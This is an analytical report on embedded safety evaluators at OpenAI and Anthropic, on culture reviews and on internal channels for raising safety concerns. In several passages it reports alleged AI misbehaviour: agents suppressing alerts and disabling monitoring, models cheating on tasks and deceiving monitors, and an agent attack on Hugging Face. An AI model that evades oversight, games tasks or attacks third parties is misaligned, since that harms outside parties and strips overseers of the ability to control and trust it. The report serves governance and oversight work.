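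Anthropic had earlier named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator, but the two companies have financial ties that could compromise Accenture's independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture might also struggle to meet the criteria that Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* attributes to Anthropic, which include not holding shares in the developer or taking funding from it. Those criteria may apply only to the most privileged evaluators, but a consultant that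 hopes to renew a large partnership still has a reason to assess the developer leniently, whatever its contract says about publication.

METR's November study of Anthropic's pace of development began earlier and was separate from the embedded team, but it gives some evidence of how the two organisations handle unwelcome results. METR used internal data and interviews with researchers to estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It published this while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and weeks after Anthropic's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic let the awkward conclusion stand but removed part of the evidence for it. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

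### OpenAI's four agreements

On September 12, 2026, Altman promised that outside evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own scope:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against the people who control them, will send six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their safeguards, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
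- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still needed an agreed scope.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them.

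All four subjects are technical. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, welcomes the choice of partners but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

Transluce has published the clearest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each team member and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives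 and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

OpenAI may also request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. This leaves a large gap for the public, because the attack on Hugging Face came out of internal testing. The committee will receive the unredacted report, which is a real safeguard because the committee can delay a launch. However, it may not act on the report, and the published terms do not commit it to telling anyone whether it does. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

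Apollo's terms on speaking to staff would cause the most trouble in a culture review. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the assessors, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

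If an engineer on the approved list told Apollo that the team responsible for reading alerts had stopped doing so in August, Apollo would ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI did, Apollo could publish the claim. If OpenAI declined, Apollo would have to find other proof, perhaps in the monitoring records, or leave the claim out and tell readers that OpenAI had declined to attest to something. The rule is partly sensible, because a careful reviewer wouldn't rely on one person's word anyway, and NRC inspectors don't either. But NRC inspectors decide for themselves what counts as confirmation, and they don't have to show an unconfirmed remark to the plant's managers, who might work out who made it. An engineer who isn't on the list can't start such a conversation with Apollo without OpenAI hearing about it.

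Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees are valuable because "they tell you what you're missing". She pointed out that no assessor can read Slack, where staff message one another. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed that autumn said the structure made it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues in his last week why outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already publicly promised access. The three had their own dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support much of what they said about access.

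OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that it has a process for giving statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for assessing safety claims. OpenAI has also agreed that it may not demand a redaction from Apollo merely because a finding is unfavourable, and that Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

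This is a fair defence of a first pilot, which OpenAI ran voluntarily, but it does not explain the difference from Altman's promise. The lack of an industry standard is also a weak excuse after October 15, because Anthropic had no standard to follow either and gave METR much more freedom. By the time OpenAI announced its agreements, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, had published minimum operating conditions called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions it worked under.

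The Apollo pilot seems to have run into trouble soon after it was announced. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If this second-hand report is accurate, OpenAI sets the pilot's scope, and Apollo may be unable to answer some of its four questions.

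### The cases side by side

The table leaves out Goodfire, which works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and METR's November agreement with OpenAI, part of which was still under negotiation.

| Review | What it examines | Access | Publication | Culture? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WilmerHale at OpenAI, 2023–24 | Altman's removal | Over 30,000 documents, dozens of interviews | OpenAI published a summary | No, one decision and one person's conduct |
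| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face, 2026 | The agents' behaviour | Three people, six days on site | METR published a report | No, one incident |
| METR and Redwood on monitoring, 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring system | Two people, under escort | Broad summary, with undisclosed redactions | No, a technical safeguard |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Models, incidents, risk management and safety practices | Six people, close to employee level | METR needs no approval; narrow redactions | Possibly in part |
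| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Whether models subvert safeguards | Six people, four months, staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence | No, models and their training |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, a handful of models, selected tests | Own report, with nothing on internal-only models | No, tests of models |

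BP's independent monitor returned to check that the company carried out the recommendations, but no reviewer in the table has an announced duty to do the same. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a further assessment in early 2027, but its purpose is to examine the tests more broadly.

### The nearest things to a culture review

OpenAI came closest to reviewing its own organisation in 2024, when its Safety and Security Committee, which then included Altman, carried out a 90-day review. The committee made recommendations in five areas, including more security staff, more openness about safety work and more testing by outsiders. Quartz reports that it also became an independent board committee with the power to delay a release. That change was useful, but insiders carried out the review, and its published recommendations dealt with structures and controls and did not cover whether staff felt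 able to object to a launch.

The outside testing that OpenAI described a year later did not fill this gap. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* divides this testing into evaluations of dangerous capabilities, reviews of the company's methods for assessing risk, and trials by subject experts. A reviewer could judge a biological weapons test to be very well designed without learning whether managers wait for its result.

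The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of outside experts to grade and compare AI developers. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that external reviews of AI risk were "far from independent". Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. Such grades can pressure a company to disclose more, but the panel doesn't have launch records or confidential interviews with a random sample of staff.

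Legal duties have not produced a public culture review either. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how they use outside evaluators, but not to hire an auditor. Under the White House accord of September 2026, OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its "safety controls", which are only part of what a culture review would cover. ITPro reports that the company presented the November agreements as part of meeting that commitment. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the nonprofit AVERI in January 2026 to press for independent audits of the leading developers (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

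California's lawsuit may reveal more about OpenAI's culture than the assessors do. ITPro reports that Bonta describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, a court can order OpenAI to hand over messages and make its managers testify under oath, which no embedded assessor can do. But the state's lawyers will look for evidence that the company broke the law, and OpenAI's lawyers will look for evidence that it didn't, so neither side has a reason to find out what an ordinary week is like for the people who read the alerts.

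METR's agreement with Anthropic would be the easiest existing agreement to extend to a review of safety culture. The assessors would need to choose interviewees at random from the staff list, promise them confidentiality, and meet them away from company premises and devices. They would also need the records of past launches and someone experienced in reviewing organisations, which is a different skill from testing models. Anthropic would reveal few trade secrets by agreeing, and OpenAI could adopt the same terms for a culture review while keeping its tighter limits on who sees its training methods.

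## Findings about culture and rulings on individual complaints

Any reviewer who promises staff confidentiality will hear complaints about particular people. An engineer might say that her manager took her off a project because she objected to a launch. Most culture reviewers treat such an account as evidence about the company and decline to decide whether the manager did wrong, even if that is all the engineer wants to know.

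Deciding her complaint is a different job with different rules:

| | Culture review | Ruling on a complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | How does this company usually treat people who object? | Did this manager punish this engineer for objecting? |
| Unit of analysis | Teams, procedures and decisions over months or years | One person's treatment |
| Standard of proof | Agreement between different kinds of evidence | A stated threshold, usually "more likely than not" |
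| Rights of the person criticised | Often only a chance to correct facts | Notice of the allegation, sight of the evidence, a chance to reply, usually an appeal |
| Remedy | Recommendations about rules, budgets and leadership | Compensation, reinstatement, discipline, or a cleared name |

When a culture review also rules on individual complaints, the hardest part is protecting the rights of the accused. A manager can't answer a charge of retaliation unless he knows what he is supposed to have done, when, and to whom, and he can normally work out from those details who complained. The reviewer has usually promised the complainant that the manager won't find out, so the same interview can't also be the basis for a fair ruling against him.

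### A regulator and a health service

In February 2026, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), commissioned an outside investigation into the conduct of its head, John Edwards. Several women told the investigator about interactions that had left them shocked or uncomfortable, according to Computer Weekly's *Former ICO boss found using 'vulgar' language with female staff*. Edwards said that he had at times shown poor judgement and made inappropriate attempts at humour. On 10 June the ICO announced that there was a "case to answer", which Computer Weekly's *ICO strips commissioner Edwards of responsibilities in HR inquiry* (2026) distinguished from a finding of wrongdoing. Edwards resigned nine days later. The government now says the investigation upheld multiple allegations.

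The culture review came after the investigation. In *Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance* (2026), Lisa Nandy, the responsible minister, told Parliament that the investigation had considered one individual's conduct but not the organisation around him. She appointed Karon Monaghan, an employment barrister, to examine behavioural norms, how the organisation hears and acts on concerns, and how leadership and accountability work in practice. Monaghan will not reopen the earlier findings or make new ones about "the conduct or performance of named individuals".

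That restriction may be hard to apply at the top of an organisation. While the investigation was under way, the chief executive, Paul Arnold, told staff that Edwards was "taking leave", according to documents that The Times obtained and Computer Weekly described. He may have had good reason to say so little about a confidential process. But Monaghan's remit includes what leaders tell staff when someone complains about the boss, and readers will take any conclusion she reaches on this as a finding about Arnold, even if she does not name him.

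The ICO (2026) says its board and the government department agreed the terms of reference after consulting the trade unions. Monaghan will examine the regulator, including its relationship with the department, so the restriction also protects senior people at a body that helped to set it. *UK privacy watchdog withholds post-Edwards review details over risk to ICO work* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the regulator had refused in August to release drafts of the terms. The government did publish the final terms on the day the review began, and most of the board joined only in September, after Edwards had left.

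Robert Francis, a barrister who had led inquiries into poor hospital care in Mid Staffordshire, faced the same question on a much larger scale when he reviewed how England's National Health Service (NHS) treated staff who raised concerns. In his terms of reference, the UK government asked him to learn from "historic cases" and to advise on how to hold people who mistreated staff to account. The terms did not forbid him to judge cases, but *Freedom to Speak Up* (2015), his report, says that it was not the review's task to investigate or pass judgement on individual cases, and that the review was not the public inquiry some people had demanded.

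Over 600 individuals and 43 organisations wrote to Francis, he and his team met over 300 people, and more than 19,500 staff answered surveys. Some accounts of the same case contradicted each other. Employers told him that some staff raised concerns to prevent action over their own poor performance. Francis accepted that this might happen but reasoned that it could not explain every case, because people in different places described such similar reactions. He concluded that the culture in many parts of the NHS deterred staff from raising serious concerns.

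The great majority of the people who wrote to him described bad experiences, but staff whose managers had thanked them and fixed the problem had less reason to write. The letters are therefore good evidence that mistreatment took similar forms across the service, but poor evidence of how common it was. The NHS's own 2013 staff survey is better evidence of that, and 72% of its respondents were confident that raising a concern was safe.

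### Testing the case for separation

The best argument for keeping rulings out of a culture review is fairness to the people who would be named. A published criticism can end a career, and a reviewer who has heard only one side, in confidence, can't fairly make one. However, leaving out a name protects someone only if readers can't work out who is meant. "The head of research discouraged objections" identifies one person, who then suffers the same damage as from a ruling, without a hearing. The vaguer "Senior leaders discouraged objections" casts suspicion on seven or eight people, most of whom may not have done so.

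Separating findings about culture from rulings on individual complaints has a more mixed effect on candour. Francis found that staff stayed silent mainly because they feared the consequences or believed nothing would change. Separation helps with the fear, because a witness doesn't have to prove a case against her boss. At the ICO this fear had some basis. Civil Service World's *Ex-senior civil servant among seven new Information Commission NEDs* reports a minister's statement that Edwards was planning legal action against a woman who had raised concerns about him. Whatever its merits, colleagues who read about such a claim would hesitate to accuse anyone by name. Business Quarter's *Information watchdog lifts NDA barriers to review* (2026) reports that the regulator has removed another obstacle by agreeing not to enforce confidentiality agreements against current or former staff who contribute.

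But separating findings about culture from rulings on individual complaints may make staff feel even more strongly that raising concerns is futile. Someone who has complained twice and had no answer may see little point in talking to a reviewer who has said she won't rule on individual complaints.

How much time a review saves by not ruling on individual complaints depends on how many there are. Suppose each of the 600 people who wrote to Francis had described one dispute, and each dispute needed three weeks of an investigator's time. The total would be 1,800 weeks, or about 40 years of work for one person. His terms gave him until the end of November 2014, and he reported the following February without judging any cases. On the same assumption, 12 disputed complaints at an AI developer would take 36 weeks of work, which three investigators could finish in about three months. That would not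 delay a serious review much, since *Reviewing reviews* (Paxton and Rutter, 2025) found that most independent reviews of government policy need at least six months. Some commissioners want quicker results. The UK Statistics Authority's published terms for a 2025 review allowed about six weeks, which would hardly be enough time to rule on even one contested dismissal.

The fourth argument against ruling on individual complaints is ongoing litigation. A reviewer and a judge who examine the same dismissal may reach different conclusions, and a witness who speaks to both gives the opposing lawyer two accounts to compare. Declining to rule on the dismissal prevents conflicting rulings but only reduces the risk to witnesses, because the lawyer can still ask for the reviewer's notes. A reviewer's promise of confidentiality doesn't normally override a court order. The Baker Panel made no transcripts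 of its interviews with workers, which also left less for anyone to demand later.

Separation does even less to protect the company. If reviewers found that OpenAI's on-call staff usually let alerts pass, plaintiffs suing OpenAI could use that finding without knowing who the staff were. OpenAI's lawyers would therefore have a reason to advise delaying the review until the lawsuits end, which could take years. A reviewer could start sooner with launches and alerts that aren't part of any lawsuit.

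### What separation can cost

Critics of separating findings about culture from rulings on individual complaints point out that patterns consist of cases. If every complaint about retaliation at a company is false, the company has no pattern of retaliation, so it seems a reviewer must decide the complaints before describing the pattern.

A reviewer can be almost sure that a company has wronged someone without being able to say whom. Suppose 12 people complain, and each complaint has a 40% chance of being well founded, given the evidence. None would be upheld under the "more likely than not" standard. Yet if the complaints are independent of one another, the chance that none is well founded is 0.6 to the 12th power, or about 0.2%. Francis made much the same argument without calculating probabilities.

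It matters whether the complaints are independent. If all 12 people accuse the same manager, and the only doubt is whether they agreed on a story together, then either all the complaints are well founded or none is, and the chance that none is remains 60%. Reviewers should therefore find out whether the complainants knew one another, and give more weight to similar accounts from people in different teams.

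A second criticism is that an organisation can use talk of learning to avoid holding anyone accountable. The government called its response to Francis and two other reports *Learning not blaming* (2015), but Francis himself had reported support for a "just culture" rather than a "no blame" culture, and said that failure to change bullying behaviour should always lead to disciplinary action. He also thought that staff would be less willing to speak up if they saw a manager moved to a new post, or even promoted, after victimising someone. If he is right, a review that leads to no rulings can damage the culture it was meant to improve.

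People who defend no-blame reviews often cite aviation. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the 1944 treaty that governs international flying, makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an accident investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. It requires countries to keep the investigation separate from any proceedings to assign blame or liability. It also restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements outside the investigation, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely harm to future investigations.

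Aviation investigators can leave fault aside because other people decide it. Regulators can suspend a pilot's licence, airlines can dismiss the pilot, prosecutors can bring charges and bereaved families can sue. An AI developer that adopts no-blame investigations without making sure that someone else is responsible for deciding fault has copied only part of this system.

Annex 13 investigators also reconstruct what individuals did in detail, such as which switch the captain moved and how many seconds later the first officer objected. The Information Commission's terms may not allow this. The investigators normally leave out names and don't say who deserves punishment, but they do make findings about conduct. A culture reviewer at OpenAI could similarly describe what the person who took the June 27 alert knew and did, and what rules they had to work with, without deciding whether to blame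 them.

Legal protection for these investigations required legislation, and it varies by country. An American statute bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in damages suits, whereas England's Court of Appeal ruled in *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014) that a civil court could use a British accident report as evidence. A company that hires its own culture reviewers can't give them even the partial protection that Annex 13 describes.

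The last criticism is that complainants get no answer. Whether that is true depends on what they asked. Francis wrote that most people who had suffered for speaking up wanted to know that patients were safe and to get on with their jobs, not to go to court. A company can answer a question about safety without ruling on anyone's conduct, by telling the engineer whether the missing test has now run and what it showed. It can't answer an employee who says she lost her job unfairly without ruling on someone's conduct, and an improved procedure for future staff is little comfort to her.

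### Five departures among twelve people

Suppose a developer's records show that 12 employees formally raised a safety concern, and five of them left within a year. Over the same period 15% of all staff left. At that rate the company would expect to lose 1.8 of the 12.

If each of the 12 had a 15% chance of leaving, independently of the others, the number of departures would follow a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly *k* departures would be the number of ways to choose *k* people from 12, times 0.15 to the power *k*, times 0.85 to the power 12 − *k*. The chances of zero to four departures add up to 97.6%, so the chance of five or more would be about 2.4%.

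Such a result needs explaining. The 2.4% is the chance of seeing records at least this unusual if raising a concern makes no difference to whether people leave, not the chance that the company is innocent. Reviewers who ran 20 unrelated comparisons of this kind would have about a 38% chance of finding at least one result this unusual even if nothing was wrong, so they should choose the comparison before they see the data.

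The choice of 15% matters more, because that rate covers all staff, including accountants and recruiters, while the 12 may be mostly safety researchers, whom rival companies are keen to hire. If researchers of the same age and seniority leave at 25% a year, five or more departures would occur about 16% of the time. At 30% a year, they would occur about 28% of the time and would hardly be unusual.

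Even with the right comparison, the departures could have an innocent cause. Someone who has already decided to leave may feel freer to object, and someone who thinks the technology is dangerous may leave on principle, however well her manager treats her. Four of the five may have worked in one team that the company closed to save money, in which case their departures would be one event rather than four independent ones. The list of 12 is also probably unrepresentative. Managers settle many concerns in conversation, so a formal log will contain more of the disputes that had already gone badly.

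Staff departures can reflect badly on a company's culture even when nobody was punished. If five people left because nobody answered their safety concerns, a reviewer can report that as a serious weakness, although all five might lose a claim for retaliation.

Reviewers also can't decide any one person's case from these figures. Suppose they were sure that punishment caused all the departures above the expected 1.8, which is 3.2 of the five, or 64%. If they then crudely applied a more-likely-than-not standard to each case, they would uphold all five complaints, even though about two of the five people would have left anyway.

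The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made this problem famous with an example about a rodeo. Only 499 of the 1,000 spectators have paid, so a spectator picked at random has probably sneaked in, but it seems wrong for the organisers to win a case against him on that fact alone. They would also need evidence about him, such as a witness who saw him climb the fence. A departing researcher would likewise need evidence about their own case, not just a percentage. That might be a good performance review in March, a written objection in April and a bad review in May that gives no new examples.

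The reviewers would next go through the files of all 12 people, including the seven who stayed, and compare each person with a colleague of similar rank who raised no concern. They would check whether the company answered the concern, whether the person's pay or duties changed afterwards, and when any criticism of their work began. If the ratings of the seven who stayed also fell, the problem extended beyond the departures. If their ratings held steady and the company had answered them all within a fortnight, the innocent explanations become more likely.

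### Keeping the two questions apart

Paxton and Rutter noted that the British government had no guidance on when to set up an independent review or how to run one.

The wording of a limit on rulings affects what a reviewer can report. A ban on findings about "conduct or performance" could stop a reviewer from reporting that a particular office approved nine launches before the last test. A ban on deciding whether anyone committed misconduct, or what should happen to them, would protect the same people while still letting the reviewer use the launch records. Terms can also require a reviewer to examine an individual case. The Home Office's *Commissioner Accountability Review* (2022) required its reviewer to establish the full facts and timeline of events that led London's police chief to step aside, and to assess whether the authorities had followed due process. The IOPC's *Independent Review*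 (2023), which the police complaints body for England and Wales commissioned about itself, fell between these approaches. It covered "what was known to whom and when", and what those people did with the information. A reviewer can answer these factual questions about individuals without recommending that anyone lose a job. Outsiders would most like answers to roughly the same questions about OpenAI's early warnings.

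A company can investigate individual complaints and review its culture at the same time, using separate people for each. The Information Commission ran them in sequence, which lets the reviewer start from settled findings. But the investigation of Edwards began in February 2026 and the review should report in the first quarter of 2027, so staff will have waited about a year. An AI developer may release several models in that time. Running both at once is faster, but the reviewers need a rule for what information the two teams can share. A sensible rule would let reviewers pass on a complaint only if the interviewee agrees, with an exception for immediate danger that they explain before the interview starts. Complaint investigators should have no access to the reviewers' notes, because the company could otherwise use the culture review to collect evidence against its critics.

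Referring a complaint to another body works only if a suitable one exists. In the NHS, Francis found that several regulators could investigate a safety concern, but they would not normally look into how an employer had handled it or treated the person who raised it. Staff could take those matters only to an employment tribunal. He proposed an Independent National Officer, who would review doubtful handling of a case and advise the employer or its regulator to act. He decided against creating a body to take over concerns from hospitals because he expected delay and bureaucracy. AI developers have no shared officer like the one Francis proposed. A reviewer who hears a serious complaint at a developer can give the employee a list of places to take it, but the employee may see this as a polite refusal.

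Anonymised accounts give readers details that a percentage leaves out. A report might describe a researcher who objected to a launch, waited three months for an answer, and learned from a colleague that his project had closed. Changing his job title or merging his story with someone else's makes him harder to identify, but also makes the account harder for the company to check or answer. Reviewers should say when they have altered details.

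When criticism will inevitably point to one person, sending that person a warning letter is fairer than wording the criticism vaguely. Under the Inquiry Rules 2006, a British statutory inquiry may not publish a significant criticism of someone until it has sent them a letter setting out the criticism and the facts behind it, and given them a reasonable time to respond. Lawyers call the practice "Maxwellisation", after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who went to court over a critical report by government inspectors in the 1970s.

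At an AI developer, reviewers might use the letter to tell the head of research that their draft blames her office for nine early launches. She might reply, with documents, that four of them happened before she took the job. The reviewers would then change the number to five. This makes the report more accurate, but the exchange can take a long time. Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war held its last public hearing in 2011 but did not report until 2016, partly because of its exchanges with people it planned to criticise. A letter can also expose a source if the criticism depends on what somebody said in private, so reviewers should base these criticisms on documents as far as they can.

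An audit of past complaints is probably the most useful of these methods for an AI developer. The auditors take a random sample of closed complaints and examine how the company handled each one, without deciding who was right. They can check whether the investigator reported to the accused person, whether anyone interviewed the complainant, and how long the result took. Based on Francis's principles, they can also check whether the company established the facts about the safety concern before it considered discipline connected with it, and whether records show that any action over poor performance had begun before the employee spoke up.

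Suppose the auditors find that in 11 of 20 files the investigator worked for the accused manager. This finding about the company holds even if every one of those managers was innocent. It also gives the 11 complainants a reason to ask for a new investigation. Reviewing files misses people who were too frightened to complain, and it may miss concerns that a manager settled in conversation. A well-kept file can also record a wrong decision. But the auditors can complete the work in weeks, without having to tell managers who has spoken to them.

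### What a court has to decide

A judge has to rule on the question of fault, which a culture reviewer can leave open. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his suit in San Francisco against the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group, the business it oversees. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes it as the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. The suit's two main claims are that OpenAI misled consumers about how safely it tested its models, and that it created a public nuisance by endangering the public and by disrupting local organisations and services, which impeded Californians' use of property.

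Bonta's widely quoted remark about an internal culture that puts growth before safety comes from his public statement about the suit. Neither legal claim requires him to prove anything about culture. To show deception, he must compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes his allegation that, despite its promises, the company developed dangerous models that cheat on tasks, try to deceive their monitors and attack third parties. He also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

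These remain allegations, and OpenAI says it has made an extensive and open effort to understand and fix such behaviour. The state's deception claim depends on whether OpenAI's public promises were false and specific enough to mislead people, so the outcome would not necessarily show whether staff cared about safety or were afraid to speak.

Evidence about culture could still help either side. California's rules of evidence generally bar lawyers from using a defendant's character to prove what it did on a particular occasion, but they allow evidence of habit or custom for that purpose. A former employee's opinion that OpenAI was careless might therefore count for little. Logs showing that on-call staff had not acted on the previous 30 alerts of the same kind would be much more useful to the state, while logs showing that they had stopped the runs in half of those cases would help OpenAI.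 A culture reviewer would want the same records, and the two sides already disagree about access to them. According to The Vanguard USA, the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and heavily edited messages, while the company says it has engaged constructively.

A lawsuit can also hold one person responsible, which culture reviewers rightly avoid doing. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General asked a court to make Altman personally liable for harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done to people in the state. The Attorney General also accuses him and the company of disregarding repeated warnings from experts inside and outside OpenAI. As a defendant, Altman can see the evidence, question the witnesses and appeal. An expert who warned him will probably have to testify under her own name.

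Bonta wants the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the allegedly risky ones and pay for its violations. Any such order has to be specific enough for a court to enforce. A judge could require OpenAI to stop a training run within an hour of a certain kind of alert, and later check the logs for compliance. An order that managers welcome engineers who raise safety concerns would be much harder to enforce.

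## How internal channels for safety concerns work

Although a court would struggle to make managers welcome safety concerns, a company can decide in advance who receives a report, how soon they must answer, and who takes over if the recipient is part of the problem.

Suppose a test engineer reads the safety documents for a model that launches in eight days. According to the documents, a program monitored every test run for dangerous behaviour, but her logs show that it monitored only 80% of them. She might think 80% is too little to justify a launch, which is a technical disagreement because honest colleagues could differ about the same number. Or she might suspect that the author knew the true figure and deliberately misreported it, which is an allegation of misconduct. She may have both worries and be unable to tell whether the second is fair, since the author could have misread a chart.

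### From report to record

At intake, a good channel lets an engineer report a concern to any of several people, in speech or writing, with or without her name. Intake fails if she has never heard of the channel, or if its form begins by asking which rule somebody broke, because a problem such as weak monitoring may not break any rule. Anonymity protects her better when she alleges misconduct than when she raises a technical concern. If only three people read the logs she cites, her argument nearly identifies her, and the engineers who assess it will want to question her anyway. An anonymous channel therefore needs a way for investigators to send her questions.

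Next, someone should acknowledge the report and tell her who is handling it. A reply within a week is usually soon enough for an allegation about a document, if someone has already secured the evidence. But a week is most of the time left before this launch, so the acknowledgement of a technical concern should also record which decision the concern affects and when the company will make that decision.

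Triage means deciding what kind of concern a report raises and how urgent it is. A compliance officer who doesn't know what the monitor does may file the whole report under "technical disagreement, team aware", and then nobody investigates the possible false statement. Sending everything to investigators is also a mistake, because the model launches while they spend a month establishing what the author knew. The officer should split the report, so that engineers look at the missing 20% now and investigators look separately at whether the author was honest.

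Conflicts of interest are fairly simple to check for in misconduct cases. If a report alleges misconduct over a document, the document's author, the author's manager and anyone who approved it should stay out of the investigation. At Boeing, managers could end up investigating reports about their own part of the company. Conflicts are harder to avoid in technical disagreements, because the only people at a developer who understand a monitoring system may be the five who built it. Excluding them would leave nobody competent to assess it, so a sensible compromise is to let them explain the system while someone with no stake in the launch date makes the decision.

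The investigation also takes two forms. For misconduct, the investigator copies the logs, interviews the author and gives them a chance to reply. The technical question involves no accusation, and the natural step is to run the monitor on the remaining tests. An investigation can go wrong by answering only one of these questions. For example, the investigator may find that the author made an honest mistake and close the file without examining the 20%.

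An investigator can decide a misconduct case by applying a standard of proof, but a technical dispute may stay uncertain however long people study it. The company should therefore name the person who decides whether to launch while the dispute is unresolved, and require that person to write down the decision and the reasons for it, not just acknowledge the concern.

The engineer should hear the outcome. Privacy limits what the company can tell her about a colleague's discipline, but it is no reason to hide why 80% was enough. She is also the most likely to notice if the company has fixed the wrong thing. If she gets no answer, she will probably keep the next concern to herself.

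An appeal to a board committee is useful when an employee thinks senior managers got a safety concern wrong. Directors can judge whether an investigation was fair. They are less able to judge whether a monitoring system works, but they can find out whether the people who approved it knew about a gap in it, and they can order a delay while an outside expert examines it. The appeal is of little use if directors see only management's summary or don't meet until a month after launch.

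Finally, the company records the concern, the decision and the reasons. If records are missing or scattered, the people handling a fifth complaint about the same monitor may not know about the first four. A company probably needs two linked sets of records, because few people should be able to read misconduct files, while engineers should be able to search technical ones.

### What the developers publish

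In April 2024, OpenAI opened the Integrity Line, a 24-hour hotline where staff can report concerns anonymously. The Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) issued on January 12 treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning the case and gives an update within 30 days unless circumstances are exceptional. In some types of cases, including retaliation, it may follow up with the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

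The section on AI safety concerns has no such deadlines. OpenAI's compliance team and relevant experts consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises on risk), or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation". The compliance team tells the employee when the review has ended, but the policy doesn't require the team to give an explanation.

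There is a good case for having separate routes for technical concerns and misconduct complaints. An engineer who thinks a monitor is weak has not accused anyone, and treating her concern as an accusation would make her colleagues defensive. Compliance officers also shouldn't settle engineering questions. But a review can properly end once it finds that the right people know about the problem, even if those people are wrong about it.

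The boundary between the routes is also hard to apply. OpenAI classes intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. It gives non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework, the policy for assessing dangerous capabilities, as an example of an AI safety concern. An employee who sees a skipped test usually can't know whether someone skipped it on purpose. But intent determines whether her report gets a deadline and an investigator, so the compliance team has to guess at it before anyone has investigated.

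The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns, judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. One improvement is the central role of the compliance team. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that the channels in the earlier policy ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. AIWI still found no appeal route, no clear account of the compliance team's independence and no published measures of how well the system works. It credits OpenAI with the new timelines without noting that the policy sets them only for misconduct.

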